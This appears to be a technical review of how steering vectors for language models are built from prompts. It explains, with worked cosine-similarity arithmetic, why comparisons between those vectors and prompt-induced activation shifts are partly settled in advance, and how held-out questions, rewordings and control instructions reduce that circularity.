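# Circular comparisons between steering vectors and the prompts they are built from

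## How steering vectors are built, and how they are compared with prompts

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's hidden state while it generates text, to make a behaviour such as flattery or answering in a particular format more or less likely. This doesn't change the model's weights or require an instruction in the text, but researchers usually build the vector from text. They run the model on two sets of inputs, record the hidden states, and subtract the average of one set from the average of the other. In several common recipes, one set of inputs contains an instruction and the other omits it or contains the opposite one. The subtraction then guarantees some of the agreement between the vector's direction and the effect of prompting. Comparing the two is circular because they share data or construction. How much agreement is guaranteed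 depends on what went into the subtraction, which varies considerably between recipes.

### Hidden states and directions

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so the value at any layer is the sum of all earlier components' contributions. The model predicts the next token from the final value. In GPT-2-XL, an older model that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues steered in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the vector has 1,600 entries. Researchers call its value at a given layer and token an activation, written h below, and call the token or tokens where they record it the readout position.

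Most recipes rest on a difference in means. Take N texts x⁺ that show the behaviour and N texts x⁻ that contrast with them, and compute at one layer

v = (1/N) Σ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/N) Σ h(xᵢ⁻)

If the texts come in matched pairs, v equals the average of the pairwise differences. Anything that contributes equally to both averages, such as the topic of a shared question, cancels, but v keeps any consistent difference between the two sides, including ones the researcher did not intend. The extraction set consists of the instructions, questions and responses used to compute v. A held-out prompt is an instruction or question from outside that set.

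To steer, the researcher adds the vector back in at the chosen layer while the model works on a new text:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards the opposite behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found that large multipliers degraded the quality of open-ended text, and kept to a narrow range. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, calculate a separate strength for each activation when they steer the format of an answer. They scale v to length one, giving u, and then add (z̄ − h·u)u, where z̄ is the average of h·u over the extraction texts that contain the instruction. This brings h·u exactly to z̄. The average of h·u would therefore be the same on steered and prompted text, because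 the target was calculated from the prompted text.

The quantity h·u is a projection, the distance that an activation extends along a direction. For any vectors a and v,

projection of a on v = (a·v) / ‖v‖

cosine similarity of a and v = (a·v) / (‖a‖ ‖v‖)

where a·v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. With a = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0) the projection is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling a doubles the projection and leaves the cosine where it was. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite ones. Two pushes of very different strength can therefore have a cosine of 1, a point that matters whenever a paper offers a high cosine as evidence that two interventions do the same thing.

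### What each recipe subtracts

The common recipes share the subtraction and differ in the text on either side of it.

| Recipe | Text on the plus side | Text on the minus side | Readout position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | a word or sentence with the property | its opposite | the tokens of the short prompt |
| Contrastive activation addition, as first published | a question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour | the same question followed by the other letter | the answer letter |
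| Instruction present against absent | a request with an instruction | the same request without it | the last token of the input |
| In-context vectors | demonstrations of the target behaviour | contrasting examples | the final tokens of the demonstrations |
| Persona vectors | responses under a system prompt that encourages a trait | responses under one that discourages it | the average over the response |

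Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to build a vector. When that vector was added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. With only one pair, there is nothing to average over, so any incidental difference between the two prompts becomes part of the vector.

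Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair with hundreds of multiple-choice questions covering seven behaviours, including corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes to oneself) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In this original form of contrastive activation addition, both sides of a pair contain the same question, and neither tells the model how to behave. They differ only in the token where the model's answer would go, so the method does not contrast a prompted model with an unprompted one. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomise which answer letter marks the target behaviour, since otherwise the vector might merely encode the difference between "A" and "B".

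The circularity therefore affects this recipe less than the others. When Panickssery and colleagues compared their vectors with system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), they had not used those prompts to build the vectors, so the result was not determined in advance. On corrigibility, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the answer matching the behaviour an average probability of 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with an encouraging system prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. On sycophancy, the prompt raised the probability from 0.63 to 0.67, while the vector lowered it to 0.60. The comparison measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether the prompt and the vector move the hidden states in the same direction.

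Papers have since used the name for other recipes, so a reader can't tell from the name alone what text a vector was built from. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses it for vectors built from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences per personality trait, with activations recorded at the last token. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) records activations before the answer begins, so the contrast has to be in the preceding text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) applies the name to any difference of means between two contrasting sets of inputs.

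Stolfo and colleagues pair a request, such as one for facts about Lionel Messi, with the same request plus a demand for valid JSON, and average the differences in activations over many requests. The resulting vector is the mean effect of adding the instruction. Such vectors carry usable information. Across four models, adding them raised compliance with format instructions from about 10% to about 30% when the text contained no instruction. The vectors also favour plausible vocabulary, with the JSON vector promoting opening braces and the German one promoting common German words. The vocabulary check could have failed, since the subtraction doesn't force the vector to favour sensible words.

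The contrast used to build in-context vectors comes from worked examples. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) re-implemented the method and added the resulting vector at every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared it with function vectors, which come from a small number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another) chosen for their causal effect when the model performs a demonstrated task. Function vectors did better on exact tasks such as naming a country's capital, and in-context vectors did better on shifting tone or sentiment. Both kinds are built from prompts that demonstrate the task, so the same caution applies when either one matches the effect of demonstrations.

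### The persona-vector procedure

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, in 2025. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reuses their pipeline and reports that it supplies, for each trait, five instructions that encourage the trait, five that elicit the opposite, and 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, 20 for extraction and 20 for evaluation. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) gives examples of the encouraging instructions. The humour instruction asks for jokes, puns and playful language, and the sycophancy instruction asks the model to agree with users even if its answers become somewhat less accurate.

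Placing every instruction before every extraction question gives 100 encouraging and 100 discouraging prompts. The model answers each prompt ten times with random sampling, which gives 1,000 responses of each kind. A second language model, acting as judge, scores every response for the trait and for coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte keep only the coherent responses for which the prompt worked, discarding encouraged responses that score below the midpoint for the trait and discouraged responses that score above it.

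The researcher runs the model on each remaining response, records the residual stream at a given layer for every response token, and averages over those tokens. The persona vector for that layer is the mean of these averages on the encouraged side minus the mean on the discouraged side. Wu and Henriksson also compute versions from the prompt tokens and from the last prompt token alone, but they steer with the response average, at a layer halfway through the model and with α fixed at 2.

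Later papers change the details. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, use 40 extraction questions and one response to each prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps an instruction and question only when the encouraged response passes the judge and the discouraged one fails. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use 275 roles, with five system prompts and 240 questions for each. They average the activations from responses that play the role, without subtracting an opposite. They make the contrast afterwards, by subtracting the mean of the role vectors from the model's default activation. Four fifths of the responses used to compute that default were also generated with a system prompt, which told the model to behave normally.

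The activations come from response tokens that the model produced with the instruction still in its context, at least in papers that describe the recording in detail, such as that of Karny and colleagues. The two sides of the subtraction therefore differ in both the instruction and the words of the response, and the subtraction does not separate these differences. The split into extraction and evaluation sets covers only the questions, so the evaluation pairs new questions with the same instructions used for extraction.

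### The claim that prompting and steering coincide

To compare a steering vector with a prompt, researchers need to express the prompt's effect as a vector too. The prompt-induced shift is the activation on a question q with an instruction (or examples) p, minus the activation on the same question without it:

Δ(p, q) = h(p, q) − h(q)

Subtracting the model's activations without the instruction from those with it is straightforward at the last token of the question. Over a response, it requires choosing which text to use, because the model would write different words with and without the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte let the prompted model write a response, run the model over that response once with the instruction and once without, and subtract token by token. This removes the difference in wording, one of the two differences that a persona vector mixes together.

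The usual claim is that steering and prompting move hidden states in the same way. Bigelow and colleagues turn this claim into a theory in which a model has some degree of belief in a latent concept, such as "I am a narcissistic character", and its behaviour follows that belief. The log odds of the belief are the log prior odds plus the log of the evidence ratio that the context provides. Steering shifts the first term, and examples in the prompt add to the second. Fitted to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this formula predicted held-out answer probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98 across five persona datasets. That is strong evidence that steering and prompting combine predictably in their effects on behaviour, but the paper only assumes that both turn the hidden state towards one concept vector.

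Heyman and Vandeputte state that prompting would amount to adding a constant vector only if the shift it causes in activations lay along a single direction and had the same size at every token. They found that the second condition does not hold. In Llama-3.2-3B, prompting for sycophancy shifted activations strongly at some response tokens and hardly at all at others, with larger shifts at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic or not. In the layer where it was applied, single-layer steering also left activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, though the gap narrowed in later layers. The steering vectors were built from the same kind of instructions that produced the shifts. This shared origin can ensure some agreement in direction, but evidently steering can still differ from prompting in the size and placement of the shifts.

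The claim already has practical uses. Karny and colleagues scored a chatbot designer's new system prompt by projecting the activation at its last token onto persona vectors, and showed the designer the scores as a forecast of the chatbot's character. They then judged participants' own expectations against those scores and concluded that participants had misjudged eleven of fifteen traits. That conclusion depends on the projection tracking how the chatbot will behave, but it might partly track how closely the new prompt resembles the system prompts used to build the vector.

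Stolfo and colleagues build a steering vector by averaging the shifts in activations that prompts cause. Comparing that vector with the shift on one of the questions used to build it means comparing an average with one of its own terms. The connection is looser for persona vectors, which are built by subtracting activations under one instruction from activations under another, with both recorded over the model's responses. But instructions are still involved on both sides of the comparison. Since both kinds of vector are built from prompts, it is unclear what their agreement with prompting can show about how prompting works.

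## Why the comparison is partly settled in advance

The clearest case is the recipe that subtracts a question on its own from the same question with an instruction. Write s(p, q) for the prompt-induced shift h(p, q) − h(q), and let v be the mean of s over the extraction set. Anyone who later computes the mean shift for the same instructions and questions gets v again, and the cosine between the two is

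(v·v) / (‖v‖ ‖v‖) = 1

This is true of any list of numbers that aren't all zero. It would hold for an untrained model, or for an instruction that the model ignores when it writes its answer.

The cosine between v and a single shift from the extraction set can be less than 1, but v still contains that shift as one of its N terms. Suppose the N shifts have equal length and are orthogonal. A single shift s₁ then has a dot product of ‖s₁‖²/N with v, and v has length ‖s₁‖/√N, so their cosine is 1/√N. This is 1 with one pair of prompts, as in activation addition, 0.22 with 20 questions, and 0.10 with 100, so the similarity due to this overlap shrinks as the set grows.

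Neither of these identities holds for new questions. The result then depends on how much two shifts have in common when they come from the same instruction but different questions.

### Five parts of a shift

Suppose that every shift is the sum of five vectors:

s(p, q) = g + t + w + u + r

The generic instruction component g appears under every instruction, and the trait component t appears under every instruction that asks for the same trait. The wording component w is specific to one phrasing. The question component u is specific to one question, since some questions leave more room for flattery than others. The residual r is specific to one combination of phrasing and question.

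For now, we assume that different parts are orthogonal (at right angles), so their dot product is zero. This includes the parts of two different wordings, questions or traits. Squared lengths then add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem. To keep the arithmetic easy, we use invented squared lengths of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 for g, t, w, u and r, which give a whole shift a squared length of 10.

The dot product of two shifts is now the total squared length of the parts they share. Two shifts with the same wording but different questions share g, t and w, so their cosine is (2 + 2 + 3)/10 = 0.7. If the wording is new and the question is the same, they share g, t and u, and the cosine is 0.6. If both are new, they share only g and t, and the cosine is 0.4. If one shift comes from an instruction for an unrelated trait on a new question, they share only g, and the cosine is 0.2.

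Researchers usually compare means rather than single shifts. The persona-vector procedure crosses 5 encouraging instructions with 20 questions, so take means of that size:

| Part | Squared length in one shift | Squared length in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction (g) | 2 | 2 |
| Trait (t) | 2 | 2 |
| Wording (w) | 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Question (u) | 2 | 2/20 = 0.1 |
| Residual (r) | 1 | 1/100 = 0.01 |
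| Total | 10 | 4.71 |

Averaging leaves g and t alone because every term contains them. Five orthogonal wording parts average to a vector with a fifth of the squared length, and the question and residual parts shrink in the same way. The cosines between two such means are much higher than those between single shifts:

| The second set uses | Cosine of single shifts | Cosine of means |
|---|---|---|
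| the same wordings, new questions | 0.7 | 4.6/4.71 = 0.98 |
| new wordings, new questions | 0.4 | 4/4.71 = 0.85 |
| instructions for an unrelated trait, new questions | 0.2 | 2/4.71 = 0.42 |

Replacing all 20 questions lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.98. This held-out result is correct, but it carries almost no information about the trait. If we set the trait part to zero, so that the instructions affect the activations only through their presence and phrasing, the squared length of the mean drops to 2.71 and the cosine across the question split is still 2.6/2.71 = 0.96.

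A question split also can't distinguish a vector built from one wording from a vector built from five, even though the first is far more tied to its phrasing. With one instruction and 20 questions, the mean has a squared length of 7.15, including the full 3 from the wording part, and new questions again give 0.98. A new wording gives 0.56, compared with 0.85 for the five-wording vector.

New wordings are a harder test, but 0.85 is still hard to interpret by itself, because an instruction for an unrelated trait already reaches 0.42. The difference between these figures reflects the trait. If the trait part were zero, both would be 0.74. Larger samples raise the unrelated trait's cosine, from 0.2 for single shifts to 0.42 for these means and towards 0.5 with more wordings and questions, because averaging removes everything except g and t. All of these figures also assume that the researcher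 chose the layer beforehand. Choosing it for its agreement on the same data used for the test, a form of double dipping, raises them further.

A vector with no information about any trait would also score fairly well. Averaging the shifts for many unrelated traits leaves only g, which in the example has a cosine of √(2/4.71) = 0.65 with the mean shift for every trait, including traits that nobody has tested.

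Biologists have run into this problem too. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, studied models that predict how switching a gene on or off changes the activity of a cell's other genes. A common score is the correlation between the predicted and real changes, both measured from untreated control cells. Under such scores, predicting the average treated cell for every gene had beaten most deep-learning systems. In 10,000 simulated datasets, this constant prediction scored better the more the control cells differed from the treated cells as a whole. To fix this, Mejia and colleagues measured every change from the average treated cell instead, so the constant prediction gets no credit.

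The same remedy for steering vectors would be to subtract the mean shift over many unrelated instructions, which removes g. The number of instructions must be large because subtracting the mean of k vectors makes them sum to zero. If the resulting vectors have equal length, the average cosine between them is exactly −1/(k − 1). For four traits that is −0.33, a disagreement as artificial as the agreement it replaced. For 300 it is −0.003, which is negligible.

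### Evidence for the separate parts

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) comes closest to measuring this split. For each concept, it crosses 5 pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions and scales the 500 activation differences to length one. It then divides the variation in their direction into a prompt effect, a question effect and an interaction between them, which correspond to w, u and r. The study finds that the question effect is the main limit on a single averaged vector. If that holds generally, the wording component in the example above is too large relative to the question component, and a change of wording would have a smaller effect than it does there.

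A table of this kind cannot separate g from t because every row uses an instruction for the same concept, so whatever all 500 differences have in common goes into a single average. To separate the two, researchers need instructions for something else.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) has such instructions for six traits. The six raw differences in means lay largely along one direction, which the paper interprets as a signal that the prompt has been modified. Linear classifiers trained to detect each trait from the same kind of activations had nearly orthogonal weights, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 in Qwen3-235B. These results fit a large g plus smaller trait-specific parts. But the dominant direction could also come from something else the six prompt sets have in common, such as a style of writing. The classifiers' weights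 don't measure how much the six differences overlap, because training rewards any direction that separates a trait's two classes and lets the classifier ignore whatever they have in common.

The role vectors of Lu and colleagues suggest that g may not be constant. After subtracting the mean role vector, they found that the direction of greatest remaining variation ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, which resemble the default assistant. The roles' positions along this direction correlated above 0.92 between any two of the three models. Role prompts therefore seem to shift activations along a common direction by different amounts. This direction cannot mark only the presence of an instruction, because most of the default responses were also generated with system prompts.

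Heyman and Vandeputte provide indirect evidence about wording. They trained small add-on modules to reproduce, token by token, the shift in activations that a prompt causes. For comparison, they measured the error from replacing one of their five sycophancy instructions with another. They were surprised to find that in Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onwards, their best module came closer to the prompted activations than the replacement instruction did.

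We would expect something similar in the worked example. Swapping one phrasing for another on the same question changes both the wording part and the residual, for a squared error of 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 out of 10. A plain average over five different wordings and 20 different questions has a squared error of only 6.71, because averaging shrinks its wording part. Heyman and Vandeputte's modules are more flexible than an average, so this can't account for their whole result, but coming closer than a paraphrase is still a fairly weak test.

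### When the parts are not orthogonal

Real activations need not split into orthogonal parts, and when they don't, the dot product of two shifts includes cross terms. Suppose that g has a cosine of 0.5 with each trait part. This might be true of sycophancy, since following an instruction already resembles agreeing with a user. The dot product g·t is then 1, and the squared length of a shift rises from 10 to 12. Two shifts for unrelated traits on new questions have a dot product of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and a cosine of 0.33, compared with 0.2 in the orthogonal case.

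If the cosine between g and each trait part is −0.5 instead, the dot product of the shifts for two unrelated traits becomes 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The cosine between the shifts is then zero, even though both contain a generic component as long as the trait part. A cosine of zero is therefore weaker evidence against a generic component than it looks.

Prompts by a single author may well share turns of phrase, and Lu and colleagues had one language model write all five system prompts for each role. Suppose that any two wording parts from one author have a cosine of 0.5. Averaging five of them then reduces the squared length only from 3 to 1.8, and the mean shift has a squared length of 5.91. Five new prompts by the same author would give a cosine of 5.5/5.91 = 0.93, while five by someone with unrelated writing habits would give 4/5.91 = 0.68. Both sets count as held-out wording, but only the second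 tests whether the vector depends on the style of the original prompts' author.

The balanced design of *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* avoids part of the difficulty. If the wording part is the gap between one prompt's average and the overall average, and the question part is defined the same way for questions, then the cross terms sum to zero over the whole table, whatever directions the parts take. Squared lengths therefore still add up on average for the prompts and questions in the table, but this isn't guaranteed for a prompt outside it.

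### Opposed prompts

Persona vectors contrast an instruction that encourages a trait with one that discourages it, so the baseline drops out:

v = s(p⁺, q) − s(p⁻, q) = h(p⁺, q) − h(p⁻, q)

When a steering vector is the difference between two means, anything that contributes equally to both cancels out. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) relies on this cancellation when it re-centres activations before comparing images with text, so the re-centring does not change its steering vectors.

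Start with a case that has only generic and trait parts, where the discouraging instruction pushes the trait the opposite way. Then s(+) = g + t and s(−) = g − t, and the vector is v = 2t. The generic part has gone from v, but it is still in s(+), the effect of the encouraging prompt. Their cosine is

cos(v, s(+)) = ‖t‖ / √(‖g‖² + ‖t‖²)

which is 1/√2 = 0.71 when g and t have equal length. If g is twice as long as t, it falls to 0.45. The vector here is a perfect copy of the trait part, so a cosine well below 1 between a persona vector and a prompt's effect is no evidence that the two push the trait in different directions.

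If we add the other parts back in and assume that those on one side are unrelated to those on the other, the squared length of v over 5 wordings and 20 questions is 4 × 2 + 2 × 0.71 = 9.42. The table compares each kind of vector with the mean shift under encouraging instructions.

| Instructions and questions behind the mean shift | Cosine with a vector from instruction against none | Cosine with a vector from opposed instructions |
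|---|---|---|
| the extraction set itself | 1 | 0.71 |
| same wordings, new questions | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| new wordings, new questions | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| unrelated trait, new questions | 0.42 | 0 |

The opposed vector has the lower cosine in every row, but it is more specific. Its cosine drops by 0.60 from new wordings for the right trait to instructions for an unrelated one, while the other vector's drops by 0.43. Ranking recipes by how closely they match the effect of prompting would therefore favor the one that kept the generic component.

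The generic part g cancels only if it is the same on both sides. If the model rarely shows a trait anyway, an instruction to avoid it may have little effect, leaving s(−) close to g. Then v is t rather than 2t, which is harmless because the direction is the same. If the discouraging instruction is longer, or odd enough to trigger a refusal, the generic parts differ and some of g stays in v.

A component can also cancel in the mean without cancelling in each difference. *TopoSteer* (2026) models the difference between a matching and a non-matching answer as the sum of a context term, a response-token term and a behaviour term. Under that model, the component that depends on which answer the text contains, rather than on which behaviour, does not affect the mean difference. It can still make the individual differences vary, so a check on single pairs may look much noisier than the vector built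 from them.

### A baseline used twice

Researchers often subtract one set of unprompted or neutral activations from several prompted sets, since that saves computation. Noise in the baseline then enters every difference. Let a and b be mean activations under two instructions and let z be the mean they both subtract. Suppose that neither instruction has any effect, so that a, b and z estimate the same point with independent errors, each with an expected squared length of σ². Then

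expected (a − z)·(b − z) = σ²

expected ‖a − z‖² = expected ‖b − z‖² = 2σ²

and the cosine comes out near σ²/2σ² = 0.5. In a residual stream with thousands of entries, if the noise is spread over many of them, the result stays close to 0.5 instead of scattering widely. Two instructions that do nothing would appear to do rather similar things.

Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026), in *When normalization induces correlation*, derive the equivalent for correlations. If X, Y and Z are independent, the correlation between X − Z and Y − Z is

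Var(Z) / √((Var(X) + Var(Z)) (Var(Y) + Var(Z)))

where Var is the variance. This gives 0.5 at equal variances and approaches 1 as Z becomes noisier. In measurements of gene activity from human airway cells, they subtracted one randomly chosen gene from all the others. The average correlation between random pairs of genes rose from 0.02 to 0.59.

The expected cosine also depends on the size of the baseline set. Kudenchuk and Hallstrom (2008), in *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control*, give the expected correlation as 1/(1 + k) when the common control group is k times the size of each treatment group. The same formula gives the expected cosine between two differences from a shared baseline when neither prompt has a real effect. A baseline four times as large as each prompted set lowers the cosine to 0.2, and a baseline a fifth of the size raises it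 to 0.83. It is easy to make the baseline too small by mistake, because each question needs only one run without an instruction but five runs to cover five instructions.

Kudenchuk and Hallstrom examined a heart-failure trial that compared a drug and an implanted defibrillator with a single placebo group. Overall, the defibrillator cut deaths by 23% and the drug had no significant effect, yet the two treatments' results had a correlation of 0.92 across subgroups of patients. Kudenchuk and Hallstrom calculated that the shared placebo group alone would produce a correlation of about 0.55. They argued that such agreement should make readers suspect the placebo group, although it tends to make them more confident in the subgroup results. They worked from published summaries, and the excess over 0.55 was borderline (p = 0.052), so this account of the trial is plausible but not established. They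 also compared the two treatments directly, without the placebo group. The equivalent for steering is h(p₁, q) − h(p₂, q), which contains no unprompted activations.

Collecting more text helps only when there is a real effect. With no effect, the differences are only noise, and ten times as much text shrinks them but leaves the cosine at 0.5. If the two instructions have real, orthogonal effects whose squared length equals the noise in each mean, the spurious cosine is 1/3, and ten times as much text reduces it to 0.08.

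Using the same questions in the prompted and unprompted sets removes much of the noise, and in some designs all of it. A large part of any activation reflects what the question is about, and if an instruction leaves that part unchanged, it cancels in every difference. At the last token of the prompt nothing else is random, because the model computes the same activation each time it reads the same text. Two instructions that leave the activation unchanged then produce shifts of exactly zero, so no spurious cosine arises.

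Averages over responses are different because the model usually samples its responses at random, so the baseline responses add noise that pairing on questions doesn't remove. Two ineffective instructions would give very short difference vectors whose cosine is still about 0.5, and the cosine doesn't reflect their length. One fix is to sample a separate set of baseline responses for each comparison. Heyman and Vandeputte's procedure also avoids the problem, because the model rereads each prompted response without the instruction, and that second reading serves as the baseline.

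In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) deliberately use the negative mean twice. To score a model on a personality trait, they average its activations on the same questions under positive, negative and neutral prompts. They subtract the negative mean from both the neutral and positive means, then project the first difference onto the second. This gives a fraction that places the neutrally prompted model between the scores a judge gave to its positively and negatively prompted answers.

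Subtracting the same negative mean twice is the right choice here, because a position along a line needs one starting point, but it pulls the fraction towards 0.5. If the prompts had no effect, noise alone would give about 0.5, the score of a half-strength trait. The pull is small when the prompts are strong. For example, if the noise in each mean is 5% of the squared distance between the two extremes, a true fraction of 0.10 becomes about 0.14. Ma and colleagues also use an explicit neutral prompt instead of an empty one, so all three means contain an instruction and much of the generic component should cancel.

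A noisy baseline is a different problem from one that is consistently offset in one direction, as the control cells were in the gene studies. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, provides a case where the two can be distinguished. He built vectors for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, and subtracted the average for neutral recordings from each. The angry and happy vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.69.

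Kuli then rebuilt every vector from two separate halves of the ten speakers. The angry vector from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the other half's angry vector and 0.60 with its surprise vector. Kuli attributes roughly a third of the original similarity between emotions to shared speakers. The remaining similarity reflects a real direction that separates these emotions from neutral speech, since the halves had no recordings in common and noise in a reused neutral mean therefore can't explain it.

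Removing the common direction completely moved the angry–happy cosine from 0.69 to −0.56. Part of that change is forced, for the same reason that subtracting the mean from four vectors pushes them apart. Steering gives a better idea of what the direction contained. With the full angry vector, a classifier's anger score for Moshi's speech reached 26% of its score for real angry recordings. Removing half of the common direction raised this to 40%, and removing all of it lowered it to 2%. The common direction made the emotions harder to tell apart, but the model needed some of it to sound angry.

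### What construction does not settle

This arithmetic doesn't determine how large the parts are. A model could respond to each phrasing of "flatter the user" in an unrelated way, so that g and t were both zero. Averaging over 5 wordings and 20 questions would still produce a vector, with a squared length of 0.71 in the worked example. Its cosine would be 1 with itself, 0.85 with the shift on new questions, and zero with the shift on new wordings.

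Different instructions may therefore not agree, so their agreement has to be measured. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors built from the same datasets with different prompt formats. Researchers can partly check for agreement within the extraction set by comparing the length of the mean shift with the lengths of the individual shifts. If 100 shifts of squared length 10 had nothing in common, their mean would have a squared length of 0.1. In the worked example it is 4.71, and 4 of that comes from the parts common to every phrasing and question. Averaging does not guarantee that such common parts exist, so finding them shows something about how the model responds to instructions.

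## Testing on new questions, new wording and unrelated instructions

Researchers who build a steering vector from prompts can still reduce what the vector and the test have in common, usually by changing the questions, rewording the instruction, changing the prompt's format, or having someone else write the prompt. Each change removes one reason the vector and the prompt's effect would agree regardless of the trait. But the test prompt still contains an instruction, so none of these changes removes the generic instruction component. That requires a control prompt with an unrelated instruction.

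### New questions

Testing on new questions removes the overlap in questions but not the overlap in wording, because the instructions stay the same. Persona-vector studies usually test this way, as *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* does (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026).

Even this simple split can go wrong if the two sets of questions overlap. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how many questions a stable vector needs. For each of 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations in Llama 2 7B Chat and compared it with vectors built from random subsets of the same 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, most question sets gave a cosine similarity above 0.95.

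Since the reference contains every subset, some of this agreement is guaranteed. Suppose that each pair's difference has a part of squared length m that all pairs share and a part of squared length 1 that is unrelated to any other pair's. The cosine between a subset of n pairs and the full set of N is then about

√((m + 1/N) / (m + 1/n))

If the pairs share nothing, m is zero and the cosine is √(n/N), which is 0.55 for 150 pairs out of 500. A cosine of 0.95 implies that m is about 0.04. With that value, a reference built from 500 different pairs would give

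m / √((m + 1/n)(m + 1/N)) = 0.91

So the overlap adds only about 0.04 here, and Braun's estimate of the number of questions needed is still reasonable. The overlap would add more for a behaviour whose pairs have less in common.

Braun repeated the exercise with an instruction in front of each question, encouraging the behaviour in one half of the pair and discouraging it in the other. The vectors then stabilised much faster, and ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most question sets. This is unsurprising if all the pairs for a behaviour carry the same two instructions, as the published example suggests, because every difference then contains the same wording component, and averaging over more questions can't shrink it.

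With the plain answer-letter recipe, Braun found that behaviours whose pairs agreed more in direction were also easier to steer, which makes agreement look like a sign of quality. Adding instructions raised the agreement, but the resulting vectors were not clearly better at steering. Some of the extra agreement probably came from the repeated text.

A different set of questions is a harder test than a random split of one set. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors built from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (exam questions) and BBH (reasoning puzzles), with a single cue in the prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, the GPQA vector, the MMLU vector and a vector pooled over all three benchmarks had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other. The pooled vector shares data with the other two, so only the comparison of GPQA with MMLU, with a cosine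 of at least 0.72, uses separate data. The BBH vector, which came from a much earlier layer, aligned with none of them.

### Reworded instructions

Rewording the instruction removes the wording component only to the extent that the new sentences differ from the old ones. If the same person or model writes both versions, the phrasing they share remains.

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports four versions of such a test. The experiments use activations from "donor" prompts to change what a model does with a "recipient" prompt, such as which programming language it uses. In one version, the donor activation is an average over four phrasings and the recipient prompt uses one of the four, so the wording still partly overlaps. In the other three, the recipient prompt uses a phrasing that none of the donor prompts use. The donor activations in those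 versions come from one fixed phrasing, a phrasing picked at random from three, or an average over three.

Most of the interventions still worked, though less often than when donor and recipient used identical descriptions. Averaging over phrasings seemed to reduce this drop. The paper suggests that the average suppresses content specific to one phrasing, which is also what one would expect from averaging. The drop shows that the vectors contained some wording that the model's behaviour depended on.

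*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) applies the test to vectors that make a model call one software tool instead of another. Vectors built from paraphrased example requests identified the right tool or switched the model to it in 22 to 30 of 30 trials, depending on the model and the measure. Ambiguous or unusual requests weakened steering more than they weakened identification. A vector's cosine can therefore still identify the right tool when the vector is less able to switch the model to it.

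The same study also added five tools to the list in the prompt, or removed five. These large changes to the prompt had almost no effect on the direction of the remaining tools' vectors, which had an average cosine of 0.975 to 0.995 with their originals. But each tool's own name and description presumably stayed the same, and those are the words most likely to determine its vector.

Testing on paraphrases of an instruction has a similar limit. Two ways of asking for flattery will both mention praise, agreement or pleasing the user. A vector that encoded only this vocabulary, and not the behavior, could pass the test. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* also found that questions contributed more variation than prompts did, so a test on reworded prompts may be easier to pass than it seems.

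### New prompt formats

Changing a prompt's format changes its sentences, and can also move the instruction, replace it with examples, or change which token the activations come from. This removes the wording component and anything tied to the prompt's layout. It may also remove the generic component if the new format has no instruction, but the test then also compares instructions with examples, which differ in other ways.

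*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, by Braun and four colleagues, has the most complete comparison of formats. They built vectors for the same 36 behaviours from the same questions, using seven types of prompt. Each type had one or more of a prefilled answer (one already in place), an instruction before the question, and five worked examples before the question. The seven types cover every combination except the one with none of these, where the text on the two sides of the subtraction would be identical.

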